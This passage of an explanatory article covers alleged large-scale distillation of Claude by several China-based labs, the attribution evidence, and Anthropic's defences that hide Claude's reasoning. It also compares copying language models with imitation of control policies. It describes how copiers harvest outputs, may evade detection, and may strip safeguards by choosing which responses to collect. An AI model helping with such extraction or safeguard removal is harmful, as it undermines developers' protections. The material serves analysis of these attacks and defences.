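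The alleged numbers have since grown. *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported a further accusation in June. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), a second-hand summary, reports that in September Anthropic named seven Chinese laboratories and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single Alibaba campaign. Three US agencies, including the FBI, made a similar accusation that month in an advisory that Javaheri and colleagues cite.

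Anthropic based its February attributions on IP addresses, metadata, infrastructure and confirmation from industry partners, according to DQ Channels' *Anthropic flags industrial scale distillation attacks*. VentureBeat reports that in Moonshot's case, Anthropic matched request metadata to the public profiles of senior staff. This evidence is more specific than a resemblance between two models' answers, but most of it is in private records that outsiders can't check. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accuses and supports export restrictions against China. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of distilling Claude*, Elon Musk, who runs a competing developer, replied that Anthropic was itself "guilty" over its training data. That is a separate question from whether the copying took place.

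Even if the counts are accurate, they measure how much text the accused companies collected, not how much their models improved. DeepSeek trained its own student models on 800,000 responses. Anthropic attributes 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 16 times as many, which would be ample if most were useful for training. Measuring the improvement would require training the same model with and without Claude's responses, which only the accused companies could do.

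Anthropic also warns that illicit copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Liang and colleagues' results suggest that whether they do depends on which responses the copier records, since student models that imitated responses to unsafe prompts became less offensive. A copier who collects only answers about programming would have no refusals to imitate.

On 12 October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported "early evidence" that new measures had cut the data copiers collect by around 90 to 99%. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports that the measures mainly protect the reasoning Claude writes before it answers, which Anthropic considers the most valuable material for copiers. The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reports that Anthropic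 named Z.ai as one company that had tried to copy Claude, and that Z.ai did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

The reduction is Anthropic's own estimate, and a developer can count only the extraction it detects. If some copiers have become better at avoiding detection, the true reduction is smaller. Hiding the reasoning may also protect less than it appears to. In Javaheri and colleagues' experiments, student models that learned without the teacher's full reasoning did worse at first, but reinforcement learning largely closed the gap.

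### Where the comparison with control policies breaks down

A CartPole copy usually starts with random weights and learns all its skill from copying, whereas a student language model has already learned from a huge amount of text. Llama3-8B is very unlikely to have learned Czech from 16 translated sentences, so the copying must mainly have taught it to use knowledge it already had. A fair return ratio for language models should therefore count the student's score before copying as zero. Shared training text also makes independent models give similar answers, so agreement between models is weaker evidence of theft.

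A copier can learn far more from a language model that shows its reasoning than from a control policy that outputs only an action, such as a push to the left, with no record of why it was chosen. R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning for each problem in a set of 2024 mathematics contests. Each token is a recorded action, and together the tokens show the intermediate steps that led to the answer.

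Exact agreement is also useless as a test for responses this long. A student that chose the teacher's token 99.9% of the time would match all 8,793 tokens in only about one response in 6,600. Students can still score well despite constant small disagreements, because many different texts reach the same correct answer.

Mistakes are also easier to correct when a model answers fixed questions, because nothing changes except the text it writes. R1-Zero, for example, learned to stop in the middle of a solution and re-evaluate its earlier steps. The robot arm in the Slide task could not correct a bad push. Language models face similar risks when they act as agents, for example by running programs or operating a computer, because their actions change the situations they face next. Anthropic alleges that MiniMax's campaign focused on agentic coding and tool use, but the experiments by DeepSeek,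 Javaheri and colleagues, and Liang and colleagues did not test how well copies perform such tasks.
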